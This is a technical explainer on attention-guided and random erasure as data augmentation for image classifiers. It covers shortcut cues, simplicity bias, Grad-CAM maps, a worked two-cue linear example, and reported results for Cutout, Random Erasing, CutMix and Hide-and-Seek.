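# Attention-guided blurring and erasure as data augmentation: can hiding what a classifier looks at make it use several independent cues?

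## What is erased, how it is found, and what success would look like

Data augmentation trains an image classifier on altered copies of its training pictures, such as mirrored or cropped ones, while keeping the original labels. Attention-guided erasure is a form of data augmentation in which a program computes which part of a picture contributed most to the classifier's output, blurs or blanks that part, and trains the classifier on the result under the same label. The hope is that the classifier learns to recognise the object from what remains, and so ends up with more than one way to reach the right answer.

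A cue is any pattern in the input that helps predict the label. In a photograph of a cow in a meadow, the cues include the muzzle, the horns, the patched hide and the grass. The muzzle is a core cue, because it belongs to what "cow" means and stays valid wherever the animal stands. The grass is a shortcut, because it predicts "cow" in the training pictures, where most cows stand in pastures, but stops predicting it elsewhere. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a study of animal recognition with camera traps, gives the example of recognition systems that handled cows on alpine pastures correctly but missed or misclassified cows on a beach.

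The pixels alone don't show that the grass is the shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) points out that this depends on the task. If the classifier were meant to name the habitat, the grass would be the relevant evidence and the animal would be the shortcut. A method that hides whatever the classifier uses most will therefore hide the muzzle in some pictures and the grass in others.

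### Why the grass is enough

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the classifier f to make the average loss over n training pictures as small as possible:

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a picture and yᵢ its label. The formula has no term for which part of the picture f uses. If nearly all the cow pictures contain grass and few others do, a classifier that just detects green texture brings the average close to zero. A few pictures of cows on beaches may do little to correct this, because a large network can memorise the exceptions, as Steinmann and colleagues note, and keep using grass for the rest.

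Classifiers also tend to learn the grass before the muzzle during training. This tendency towards simple functions is called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked a handwritten digit on a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so that either half alone nearly determined the label. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shah and colleagues checked this by swapping in halves from randomly drawn pictures. Random digits reduced accuracy to chance, while random photographs didn't change it, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%. On synthetic data, networks even relied on a simple cue that was right 95% of the time instead of complex cues that were always right.

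Another result from Shah and colleagues is the best argument for erasure. When they removed the simple cue from the synthetic data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex cues and reached 100% accuracy. But those networks were never trained on the simple cue, so the experiment shows one cue replacing another, not a network using both. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on real photographs similarly depend on a few directions of the input. Their remedy is to train several models in turn, each on features that the earlier ones did not use. The resulting models withstood random noise better.

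Gradient starvation explains the same neglect at the level of single training steps. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a picture contributes a smaller correction as the classifier's probability for the right label approaches one. Once the classifier can label a picture of a cow on grass "cow" with probability 0.99 from the grass alone, that picture barely changes any parameter, including those that could have come to detect a muzzle. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which includes a test where a network trained on brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats classifies unaltered ones.

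Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, made the idea precise. Write sᵢ for the strength of feature i in the training data and zⱼ for the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0,

that is, if strengthening one feature weakens the learned response to the other. They proved that this happens with two classes and two coupled features of unequal strength, in a simplified model of a very wide network. In a small two-dimensional example, a slight shift of the data points that made one axis sufficient was enough for the network to disregard the other axis. Longer training, weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training) did not bring it back. Their own cure changes the loss, by penalising large output scores. Erasure changes the picture: without the grass the probability of "cow" falls, the loss rises, and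 the training signal returns. What that signal then teaches depends on what the mask has left visible.

However, the cue that a simplicity-biased learner prefers can change with the number of training examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as choosing the solution that minimises the length of the model's description plus N times its excess error per example, where N is the number of training examples. With few examples, the learner uses the simple shortcut. With more, the core cue's lower error can outweigh its complexity, and with more still, the learner may switch to a complicated shortcut, such as a large set of watermarks, if that predicts better. The paper's experiments with coloured, watermarked digits followed this pattern. In these terms, hiding the grass raises the grass-only solution's error per example, but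 it does not make the muzzle the alternative with the lowest total.

### Finding the region to hide

An attribution map gives each location in the picture a score for its estimated contribution to the output. The class activation map, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, works for convolutional networks that end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the activation of feature map k at grid cell (i, j), and Z the number of cells. The network averages each feature map over the grid, multiplies the average by a learned weight wₖ for the class "cow", and adds up the results to get the class score S. Because these are all sums, their order does not matter:

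S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) ]

The expression in square brackets is the map. Apart from any constant term, the score is the map's average over all cells, so each cell's value is its share of the evidence for "cow".

Most networks do not end in this way, and rebuilding them costs accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by taking the weights from gradients:

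αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

The weight αₖ measures how much the cow score would rise if feature map k became slightly more active, averaged over the grid. Taking the maximum with zero (a ReLU) drops the cells that count against "cow", which often belong to other objects. On a network of the kind Zhou and colleagues used, αₖ equals wₖ up to a constant factor. Computing the map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The older procedure of covering patches one at a time and recording the drop in the score gives similar maps but takes far more computation. Both methods give coarse maps. For the network VGG-16, the map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which a program then enlarges to the size of the picture.

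The literature often calls these maps "attention maps", but they don't require an attention mechanism. Selvaraju and colleagues obtained them from captioning networks that had none. An attention layer, by contrast, is a trained part of some networks. It outputs a weight for each location and multiplies the features by it, so its map helps produce the answer. Attention weights in a transformer work differently. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, represents each as a vector, and uses the weights to set how much of each vector flows into the others. An extra vector, the CLS token, collects information from the patches for the final decision. A large weight shows where information came from, but not whether it raised or lowered the score for "cow". Evidence in the patches can also be lost before the final decision. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) reports that,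 in some of one vision transformer's errors, many patch vectors gave the correct object when decoded separately.

### The general formula

Nearly every method of this kind fits one equation:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · r(x)

The mask M is 1 at pixels to hide, 0 at pixels to keep, and in between where the transition is gradual. The function r supplies the fill, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The altered picture x′ keeps the label of x. Setting r(x) to zero everywhere turns the hidden region black, while setting it to a blurred copy of x removes the region's detail but keeps its rough colours. Noise, inpainting and patches from other pictures are also used, and each fill leaves its own traces in the picture.

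The mask can be random, which requires no knowledge of the classifier, or guided by an attribution map. A guided mask needs a cut-off that sets how much of the image to hide. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) warn in *MaskTune*, a method that masks what an already trained model relied on, that small masks barely affect the model and large ones may destroy the useful signal (over-erasing). For example, if the mask covers the whole cow in an image labelled "cow", the model can fit the image only by using irrelevant context or by memorising it.

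A mask computed once, from a finished model, hides the cue that was strongest at that moment. Recomputed masks follow the model as it changes, but they take more computation and may keep pushing the model from one cue to another. The share of pictures altered also matters. If every picture loses its grass, nothing in training keeps the grass detector in use, whereas a mixture of intact and altered pictures at least lets training reinforce both the grass detector and the detectors for other cues.

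### What a second cue would look like in a test

Cues are independent if each is enough to identify the label on its own and they tend not to fail on the same images. An animal's muzzle and hide pattern are more independent than its muzzle and horns, which a fence post in front of the head would hide together. If each of two cues misleads on 10% of images and their failures are statistically unrelated, both fail on only 1% of images, but the second cue adds nothing if it fails on the same images as the first. Erasing a cue may also lead to a cue swap, where the model switches to another cue and still depends on only one.

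Two kinds of test bear on this. In a missing-cue test the experimenter removes one cue and leaves the others. In a conflicting-cue test one cue points to the wrong class. Suppose a classifier has learned cows from meadows and camels from deserts:

| What the classifier uses | Cow on a blank background | Meadow with the cow blanked out | Cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | guess | "cow" | "camel" |
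| Animal only | "cow" | guess | "cow" |
| Both, background weighs more | "cow" | "cow" | "camel" |
| Both, animal weighs more | "cow" | "cow" | "cow" |

The conflicting-cue test in the last column cannot distinguish a classifier that uses only the animal from one that uses both cues but relies more on the animal. A classifier that can use both cues also fails this test if it weights them wrongly, so only the missing-cue tests measure how many cues a classifier can use.

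Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran both kinds of test on nine broad classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They cut out the foregrounds and pasted them onto other backgrounds. When the backgrounds were random instead of from the right class, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and by 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes. A network they then trained on random backgrounds gained 22.3 points on pictures whose background came from a wrong class, an excellent result in a conflicting-cue test. But it scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone, where guessing gives 11%, because it had stopped using the background. It also lost some accuracy on the original pictures. This is a success for someone who wants robustness to odd backgrounds, but it isn't evidence that the network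 used a second cue.

Current models still depend on context. Across 35 models, Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 points when objects were placed on a neutral background. Six representative models still predicted the right class in 13.3% of pictures with the object removed. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower when the pasted background was the least related to the object than when it was the most related. The two drops are measured from different baselines, so they don't show whether a neutral or an unrelated background reduces accuracy more.

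Conflict tests are also limited because they measure only which cue a model prefers. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a model may follow the more conspicuous cue in a conflict without depending on it in ordinary pictures. They therefore suppressed one cue at a time. A conventionally trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% when they shuffled small patches to destroy local shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also object to the usual score, which divides the number of answers that follow shape by the number that follow either shape or texture. A model with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Reporting accuracy for each cue separately avoids this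 problem.

Worst-group accuracy applies the conflicting-cue test to natural pictures. The experimenter divides the test set into groups by label and shortcut, computes accuracy in each, and reports the lowest. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and gender is the shortcut. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues count 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training pictures, or 0.85%. A classifier that called every man dark-haired and made no other mistake would have an average accuracy above 99% on that training set, but zero on blond men. However, a classifier that uses only hair colour can still get a high worst-group score.

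### Why a wider map proves little

Papers on guided erasure often show attribution maps from before and after training and note that the highlighted area has grown. But that area depends on several things besides the number of cues, including how the network pools its final grid. Zhou and colleagues compared a version of GoogLeNet that averaged the grid with one that took its maximum. Averaging rewards activation over the whole object, while taking the maximum rewards a single strong spot. The averaging version located objects better, but the two had nearly the same classification error, 35.0% and 35.6%.

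The outlined region also depends on the cut-off, which Zhou and colleagues set at 20% of the map's highest value. Suppose the muzzle scores 10 and the flank 1.5. The cut-off is 2, so the flank stays outside. If further training only weakens the muzzle to 6, the cut-off drops to 1.2 and the flank enters the region, although its own contribution has not changed. The region's size also doesn't show how many cues the classifier uses. A meadow is one cue spread over half the picture, while the shape and colour of a muzzle are two cues in the same few cells. A wide map can also come from parts that are sufficient only together, so that hiding any one of them breaks the classification. To check for this, one has to hide each part in turn and measure the remaining accuracy.

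## A classifier with two cues, worked by hand

A linear classifier with two cues is small enough to solve on paper, and it already shows when erasure adds a cue and when it only swaps one. Let the label y be +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel", and let each picture consist of two numbers:

x = (3y, y)

The first number is a strong cue, say a wide meadow, and the second is a weak cue, say a small muzzle. Both have the right sign in every training picture, so either alone would be enough. The classifier multiplies the two numbers by weights w = (w₁, w₂), adds the results, and answers "cow" if the score w·x is positive. Training requires y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every picture. Many pairs of weights meet this requirement, and the calculation below uses the pair with the smallest squared norm, w₁² + w₂².

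This choice approximates what ordinary training does. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of the minimum-norm solution (also called the max-margin classifier), even though the loss doesn't penalize the norm. Only the direction of the weights affects the classifier's answers, because doubling both weights doesn't change the sign of its output.

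### Three training sets

If all pictures are intact, the weights must satisfy 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest that do are w = (0.3, 0.1). On a cow picture, the strong cue contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the score and the weak cue contributes 0.1. The ratio is nine to one because a contribution of c adds c²/9 to the squared norm of the weights if it comes from the strong cue and c² if it comes from the weak one.

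Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, give the general form of this penalty as Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ, where λₖ is the variance of the data along direction k and vₖ is the weight on that direction after rescaling it to variance one. The same vₖ adds less to the sum when λₖ is large, so the classifier prefers directions with large variance. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights creates the same preference. Their remedy, whitening, removes the correlations between features and gives every direction the same variance. On artificial data, it brought worst-group accuracy close to 100% when there were fewer noise features than examples. Whitening can't help in the two-cue example because the two cues never vary separately, but erasure can make them do so.

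If we erase the strong cue in some pictures and leave the others intact, the erased pictures are (0, y), which requires w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights are then w = (0, 1), because with w₂ = 1 the intact pictures already score 1, and any weight on the strong cue would increase the norm. The result is a cue swap, even though the strong cue is still present and correct in all the intact pictures.

Finally, suppose we erase the strong cue in some pictures and the weak cue in others. The weights must then satisfy w₂ ≥ 1 and 3w₁ ≥ 1, so w = (1/3, 1), and each cue contributes 1. The squared norm is 10/9, compared with 1 for the swapped classifier.

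The scores for a picture with y = +1 are:

| Picture | Plain training, (0.3, 0.1) | Strong cue erased, (0, 1) | Each cue erased in turn, (1/3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues present | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strong cue missing | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak cue missing | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong cue reversed | −0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak cue reversed | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |

The classifier with two equal cues keeps a score of 1 whichever cue is missing. If one cue is reversed, the two cancel and the score is zero, so the prediction is a guess. When the strong cue is missing, the plain classifier scores 0.1, which has the right sign, but a small disturbance would flip it.

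A third cue breaks the tie. If each of three cues contributes 1, reversing one leaves a score of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. To force contributions of that size, training must erase two cues at a time, so that some pictures contain only one. Erasing one cue at a time has a weaker effect. With strengths 3, 1 and 1, it makes each cue contribute 1/2, so reversing one still leaves a score of 1/2. Both classifiers get a picture wrong when two cues are reversed together, so the third cue has to fail on different pictures from the other two.

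### The same numbers with the labels exchanged

Suppose the animal fills most of the picture and the meadow is a narrow strip behind it. The strong cue is now the core cue and the weak cue is the shortcut. None of the numbers change, so erasing the strong cue still yields w = (0, 1), a classifier that uses only the background. A cow on sand is now the row "weak cue reversed". Plain training correctly scores it 0.8, but training with the animal erased scores it −1, "camel". Even the classifier with two equal cues does worse than plain training here, because its score drops to zero. Whether the second cue helps on such pictures depends on whether it is the animal or the background, and the training procedure doesn't determine that.

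### Pictures with nothing left

A picture with both cues erased is (0, 0). Its score is zero whatever the weights, so no classifier meets the requirement of 1. Adding a constant to the score does not help, because a cow picture and a camel picture are identical once both cues are erased, but they have opposite labels.

Real pictures also contain accidental detail, such as a particular pebble, which makes a fit possible. We can represent this detail by giving picture i one extra number of size r that is zero in all the others. A weight of yᵢ/r on that number fits the picture by memorising it, and contributes nothing to any new picture.

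Memorising can also compete with a cue that is still visible. Take n pictures that show only the weak cue, each with its own accidental detail of size r. The minimum-norm weight on the weak cue is then

w₂ = n / (n + r²)

With r = 10, ten such pictures give w₂ = 0.09, so the classifier mostly memorises them, while a thousand give w₂ = 0.91. A few erased pictures may therefore teach the classifier little about the weak cue, even when the mask is perfect.

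In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed this kind of memorisation without any erasure. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features: a core cue that was always right, a shortcut ten times as large that was right in 90% of examples, and noise. The model reached 100% training accuracy, but its accuracy was about 30% on new examples where the shortcut was wrong, because it had used noise rather than the core cue to fit such examples in training.

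### Deleting the worst feature each time

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, treated feature deletion as a game. One player chooses the weights. The other then deletes K features from each example, choosing those whose loss does the most damage. The first player solves

min over w of ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max over αᵢ of [1 − yᵢ w·(xᵢ ∘ (1 − αᵢ))]₊

Here αᵢⱼ is 1 if the opponent deletes feature j from example i and 0 otherwise, with exactly K ones per example. The symbol ∘ multiplies entry by entry, [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero, and C sets the weight of errors relative to the norm. For given weights, the opponent's best move is to delete the K features with the largest contributions yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ. Guided erasure does roughly this with an attribution map.

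In the two-cue example with K = 1, the cues contribute 3w₁ and w₂ to the score. The opponent removes the larger contribution, leaving min(3w₁, w₂). This is at least 1 only if both contributions are at least 1, and the smallest weights that achieve this are (1/3, 1). So if C is large enough to enforce a remaining score of at least 1, worst-case deletion produces the classifier in which both cues contribute equally.

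The result depends on the opponent being able to change its move after seeing the new weights. If a program trains on intact pictures, erases the strong cue and retrains, the weights become (0, 1). The weak cue now contributes most, so the program erases it next. If it also keeps the pictures from the previous round, it reaches (1/3, 1). If it discards them and trains only on the intact and newly erased pictures, it gets (1/3, 0), and the next round switches back to the weak cue. Globerson and Roweis also derive an equivalent dual problem that permits fractional deletions. In the two-cue example, its solution deletes nine tenths of the strong cue and one tenth of the weak cue, and the classifier keeps using the strong cue because of that one tenth.

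In their experiments, the worst-case classifier did handle missing features better than a support vector machine, a standard max-margin method. In an artificial task with one dominant feature among twenty, the support vector machine's error rose as they deleted that feature from more test examples, while the worst-case classifier's error stayed roughly constant. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 50 training examples per digit, the worst-case classifier also lost less accuracy than the support vector machine when they deleted random pixels from the test pictures.

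The same danger appeared with the digits. With K = 50, the opponent removed the pixels that distinguished a five from a three, leaving an image that looked like a three but was still labeled "five". For fours and sevens with 50 random pixels missing, the error was lowest when the classifier planned for 25 worst-case deletions, and it rose with larger values of K.

### Weight undertraining

The plain classifier gives the weak cue a weight of 0.1, although the cue would need a weight of 1 to meet the requirement alone. *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning* (Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum, 2006) calls this weight undertraining, where a few strong features keep the weights of weaker ones small, even if the weaker ones together are just as informative. The paper cites Dean Pomerleau's account of a network that learned to steer along a dirt road with a ditch always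 on the right. When the vehicle drove back the other way, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side. The network had features for the road's edges but had hardly learned to use them.

Sutton and colleagues reproduced the effect with ten weak features and one strong feature, which was the sum of the weak ones plus a little noise. The more informative they made the strong feature, the more accuracy the classifier lost when they removed it at test time, even though the ten weak features still carried the same information.

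Sutton and colleagues' remedy is to train separate models on separate groups of features and combine them. Applied to the two cues, this gives (1/3, 0) and (0, 1), whose average is (1/6, 1/2). This average has the same direction as (1/3, 1), so the two cues contribute equally without anything being erased from a picture. On two language tasks, the method raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 85.45% to 86.61% for finding names and from 94.34% to 94.77% for finding noun phrases. In one variant, the combined model is an ordinary model with averaged weights, so standard training could have produced it but did not. However, Sutton and colleagues chose the feature groups by hand. Nobody has listed the features in a photograph, so guided erasure needs an attribution map.

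### Stopping before the limit

Training approaches the minimum-norm solution as the number of steps t goes to infinity. Soudry and colleagues showed that the distance to it shrinks only like 1/log t, and in some special cases like log log t / log t. The cue swap above is one of these cases, because the intact pictures score exactly 1 under w = (0, 1) but don't help determine w.

The path can be calculated. Let half the pictures be intact and half lack the strong cue, start from zero weights, and use the exponential loss e^(−score), which behaves like the logistic loss once the scores are large. Write a = 3w₁ for the strong cue's contribution on an intact picture and b = w₂ for the weak cue's. Very small gradient steps keep the two on the curve

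9b = a + eᵃ − 1

When a reaches 1, b is only 0.3. The contributions are equal at about 3.3, where the average loss is about 0.02. When a reaches 5, b is about 17. The strong cue's contribution never falls, but the weak cue's eventually outgrows it. Going from equal contributions to a = 5 takes nearly a million times as long as reaching equality. Erasing just the strong cue can therefore leave a classifier with two useful cues if training stops at a suitable time. MaskTune, for example, fine-tunes for a single epoch.

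The share of erased pictures matters for the same reason. In the limit of long training, a single picture without the strong cue is enough to cause the swap, provided there is no accidental detail to memorise. Early on, the gradient follows the average of yx over the training set, so one picture in a thousand hardly affects it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested this in neural networks by copying the training pictures in which the shortcut agreed with the label until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copies don't change the max-margin classifier, but the networks relied more on the shortcut. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that giving training examples unequal weights had a clear effect on networks early in training, which then faded. Penalising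 the squared size of the network's own weights restored part of the effect, but dropout did not.

### What the linear model leaves out

In the example each cue is given as a number, but a network must first learn to detect it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network in which the core cue is a non-linear combination of inputs and the shortcut is linear. The shortcut competes with the core cue during training and eventually suppresses it. A weak cue in a real network may therefore have no usable detector when erasure begins. However, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) found in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* that augmentation changes the relative importance of features more in non-linear models than in linear ones.

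Erasure can also help by removing some of the noise that a network would otherwise memorise, an effect the two-cue calculation omits. Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, prove that hiding random patches lets a two-layer network learn rarer features this way than plain training does. But each picture in their model has only one patch with a feature that identifies its class, so the proof does not address whether a network learns two cues in the same picture.

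The loss function also affects which cues a classifier uses. Puli and colleagues propose losses that push all training scores towards the same value, and they prove that in their linear task a classifier with exactly equal scores uses only the core cue. Such a loss would discourage a classifier from using two redundant cues, because an intact picture would then score 2 and an erased one 1. The preference for strong cues does not come only from the max-margin limit, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also finds shortcut learning with the squared loss.

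Finally, the example assumes that the mask removes a cue completely and adds no new one. In a photograph, the mask may cover only part of a shortcut, which changes the requirements on the weights, and the fill may itself become a cue.

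## Random rectangles: Cutout and Random Erasing

The simplest masks don't depend on the classifier. Cutout and Random Erasing, both published in 2017, hide a rectangle at a random place in a training picture and keep the label. They are the baseline for guided erasure, because an attribution map is only worth computing if it gives better results than a random mask of similar size.

### The two algorithms

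DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, normalise the pixel values so that zero stands for the average colour. In every epoch (one pass through the training set), they pick a random pixel in each picture and set a square of fixed size around it to zero. They found that letting the square extend past the picture's edge was critical to good results, and they suggest that the network needs to see some pictures almost whole. Keeping the square inside the picture but applying it to only half the pictures worked about as well.

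The square's size mattered more than its shape. As the square grew, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, eventually below that of plain training. The best side length was 16 pixels on CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, but 8 pixels on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. DeVries and Taylor's explanation is that telling a maple from an oak depends on small details that the rest of the picture can't replace.

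Random Erasing, from Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, varies the size and shape as well as the position:

1. With probability 0.5, leave the picture unchanged and stop.
2. Otherwise, draw the rectangle's area S between 2% and 40% of the picture, and its ratio of height to width r between 0.3 and 3.33.
3. Set the height to √(S·r) and the width to √(S/r).
4. Draw a random point for the top left corner. If the rectangle doesn't fit inside the picture, go back to step 2.
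5. Replace each pixel in the rectangle with a random value between 0 and 255.

Both methods reduced the test error on intact pictures, even for networks that already trained on mirrored and cropped copies (errors in %):

| Method and network | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-10, with | CIFAR-100, without | CIFAR-100, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout, ResNet-18 | 4.72 | 3.99 | 22.46 | 21.96 |
| Cutout, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 3.87 | 3.08 | 18.8 | 18.41 |
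| Random Erasing, ResNet-18 (pre-activation) | 5.17 | 4.31 | 24.50 | 24.03 |
| Random Erasing, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 3.80 | 3.08 | 18.49 | 17.73 |

The hidden pixels have to form a block. When Zhong and colleagues replaced scattered single pixels with noise, the ResNet-18's error rose from 5.17% to between 5.38% and 6.52%, depending on how many pixels they replaced. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so scattered gaps hide little of a feature such as a muzzle. The choice of fill had a smaller effect. Random noise and the average colour gave almost the same error (4.31% and 4.35%), while black gave 4.62% and white 4.85%.

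### Tests with covered pictures

Higher accuracy on intact pictures doesn't show that a network has learned a second cue. Zhong and colleagues came closer to testing this by also covering parts of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. With half of each picture covered, the error was 56.36% after Random Erasing and 75.04% after plain training, while random guessing would give 90%. However, the test rectangles had the same noise fill and range of shapes as the training rectangles, so some of the difference may come from learning to ignore blocks of noise. Separating this from learning new cues would require a test with a different kind of cover.

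DeVries and Taylor gave occlusion as their main motivation but tested only on intact images. In a ResNet-18 trained with Cutout, they found that the early layers responded more strongly overall and the deeper layers had more activations at the top of the range. They interpret this as the network taking a wider variety of features into account. But this evidence is indirect and has the same weakness as a wider attribution map, because a unit can respond strongly without the final decision depending on it.

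### The targeted version came first

DeVries and Taylor originally designed Cutout to hide what the network responded to most. In each epoch, the program stored the most strongly activated feature map for each picture. In the next epoch, it enlarged this map to the picture's size and hid every location where the map was above its mean. The masks often covered heads, legs or wheels. This version performed well, but random squares of a fixed size performed just as well without stored maps, so DeVries and Taylor dropped the targeting. They give no figures for the targeted version.

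This result is a limited warning for guided erasure. The map recorded strong activation of any kind, whether or not it raised the score for the correct class, and it was one epoch old. The comparison also used ordinary test images, on which a network that uses two cues may score no better than a network that uses one.

Random squares also have some of the same effect as guided ones. A square with a side of 16 pixels on a 32-pixel picture covers any given pixel near the centre in a quarter of the epochs, so a small muzzle in the middle would be hidden in about 50 of the 200 epochs of DeVries and Taylor's CIFAR training. If a second small cue lies more than 16 pixels away, the square hides each cue in some epochs but never both at once. Erasing each cue in turn led to equal contributions in the two-cue calculation, and random squares erase the cues separately in this way without an attribution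 map.

Random squares don't work for every cue. A 16-pixel square can't cover a meadow that fills half the picture, so the network can go on using the grass. Random squares also hide a mark in the corner less often, because they cover a corner pixel in only about one epoch in sixteen. Guidance should therefore help most with cues that random squares rarely hide, if the guided mask is large enough to cover them.

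Zhong and colleagues made another comparison in object detection, where the network must also draw a box around each object. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a detector trained without erasing reached a mean average precision (a summary of detection accuracy) of 69.1%. Erasing random rectangles anywhere in the picture raised this to 70.5%, erasing them inside the annotated object boxes raised it to 71.0%, and doing both raised it to 71.5%. A-Fast-RCNN, an earlier method that trains a second network to generate occlusions, reached 71.0%. Using the object's location therefore added half a point, but learning what to hide did no better than erasing random rectangles inside the boxes.

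### Hide-and-Seek and CutMix

Singh and Lee (2017), in *Hide-and-Seek*, wanted to find whole objects using only class labels, where earlier methods often found just the most distinctive part. They divide each training image into a grid and hide cells at random, then show the whole image at test time. They report better localisation on ImageNet than previous methods of this type. But Fong and Vedaldi (2019), in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, note that classification accuracy fell as localisation improved.

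CutMix, by Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, fills the rectangle with the matching patch from another training picture and changes the label. For pictures A and B, the program draws λ uniformly between 0 and 1 and replaces a fraction 1 − λ of A's area with pixels from B. The new label is

ỹ = λ·y_A + (1 − λ)·y_B

Yun and colleagues object that Cutout wastes the hidden pixels, which the network could have learned from. CutMix instead fills the hidden region with a patch from another image and weights the two images' labels only by area. A patch from a cat picture therefore counts towards the "cat" label even if it shows only a sofa.

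On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had an error of 23.68% with standard training, 22.93% with Cutout and 21.40% with CutMix. On CIFAR-100, a larger network had an error of 16.45% with standard training, 16.53% with Cutout and 14.47% with CutMix. Yun and colleagues also used class activation maps to locate the objects in ImageNet pictures. Localisation accuracy was 46.3% with standard training and hardly changed with Cutout (46.7%) or CutMix (47.3%).

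### Why hiding parts had not helped on ImageNet

Before 2019, hiding parts of pictures had improved classification on small datasets like CIFAR but not clearly on ImageNet. One hypothesis was that the training made networks more robust to occlusion, but the test pictures couldn't measure this because photographers usually place their subject in the centre and in full view. Fong and Vedaldi argue that the training procedure was the problem, since they improved accuracy on the same unoccluded test pictures.

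Fong and Vedaldi duplicated every batch, the group of pictures from which the network computes one update, and hid parts of the pictures in only one copy. On a ResNet-50, this raised accuracy from 76.40% to 77.02% with Hide-and-Seek masks, and to 77.25% with six random squares, each 84 pixels wide, on pictures 224 pixels wide. Duplicating the batch without hiding anything left accuracy at 76.40%, so the gain here came from the masks. To check whether the duplication was necessary, they also trained networks on unduplicated batches, where each picture was either intact or partly hidden by a Hide-and-Seek grid. Nearly all of these networks did worse than a network trained without masks, even when half the pictures stayed intact.

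The masks look less useful in another of their experiments. Batch augmentation also puts several copies of a picture in one batch, but it crops and mirrors each copy differently. Cropping and mirroring alone raised accuracy to 77.27% with two copies and 77.71% with four. Masking random squares as well raised these figures to 77.50% and 77.82%. With four copies, masking contributed only about 0.1 points of the 1.4-point total gain, close to the variation between training runs.

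Fong and Vedaldi conclude that the gain requires some form of batch augmentation, but Cutout improved a ResNet-50 by 0.75 points without duplicated batches in Yun and colleagues' experiment. Yun and colleagues trained for 300 epochs instead of 100, so longer training may have a similar effect to batch augmentation. The network also doesn't need intact images. With four copies of each image in the batch, hiding parts of every copy gave 77.75% accuracy, almost the same as leaving half the copies intact.

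The size of the network mattered more. For AlexNet and two versions of VGG-16, which are older and less accurate, the best Hide-and-Seek masks added less than 0.1 points over duplicated batches alone. AlexNet did best when the masks hid 10% of the picture on average, while the ResNet-50 did best at 50%, the highest level tested.

Fong and Vedaldi also compared random squares with guided ones, again with duplicated batches. For the guided squares, they computed an attribution map for the correct class, placed one 56-pixel square over the highest-scoring region, and shifted it randomly by up to 16 pixels. On ResNet-50, guided squares gave 76.21% to 76.57% accuracy, depending on the layer that supplied the map, while one random square of the same size gave 76.72%. On AlexNet, guided squares gave 57.33% to 57.42%, and a random square gave 57.32%. Guidance made no clear difference on either network.

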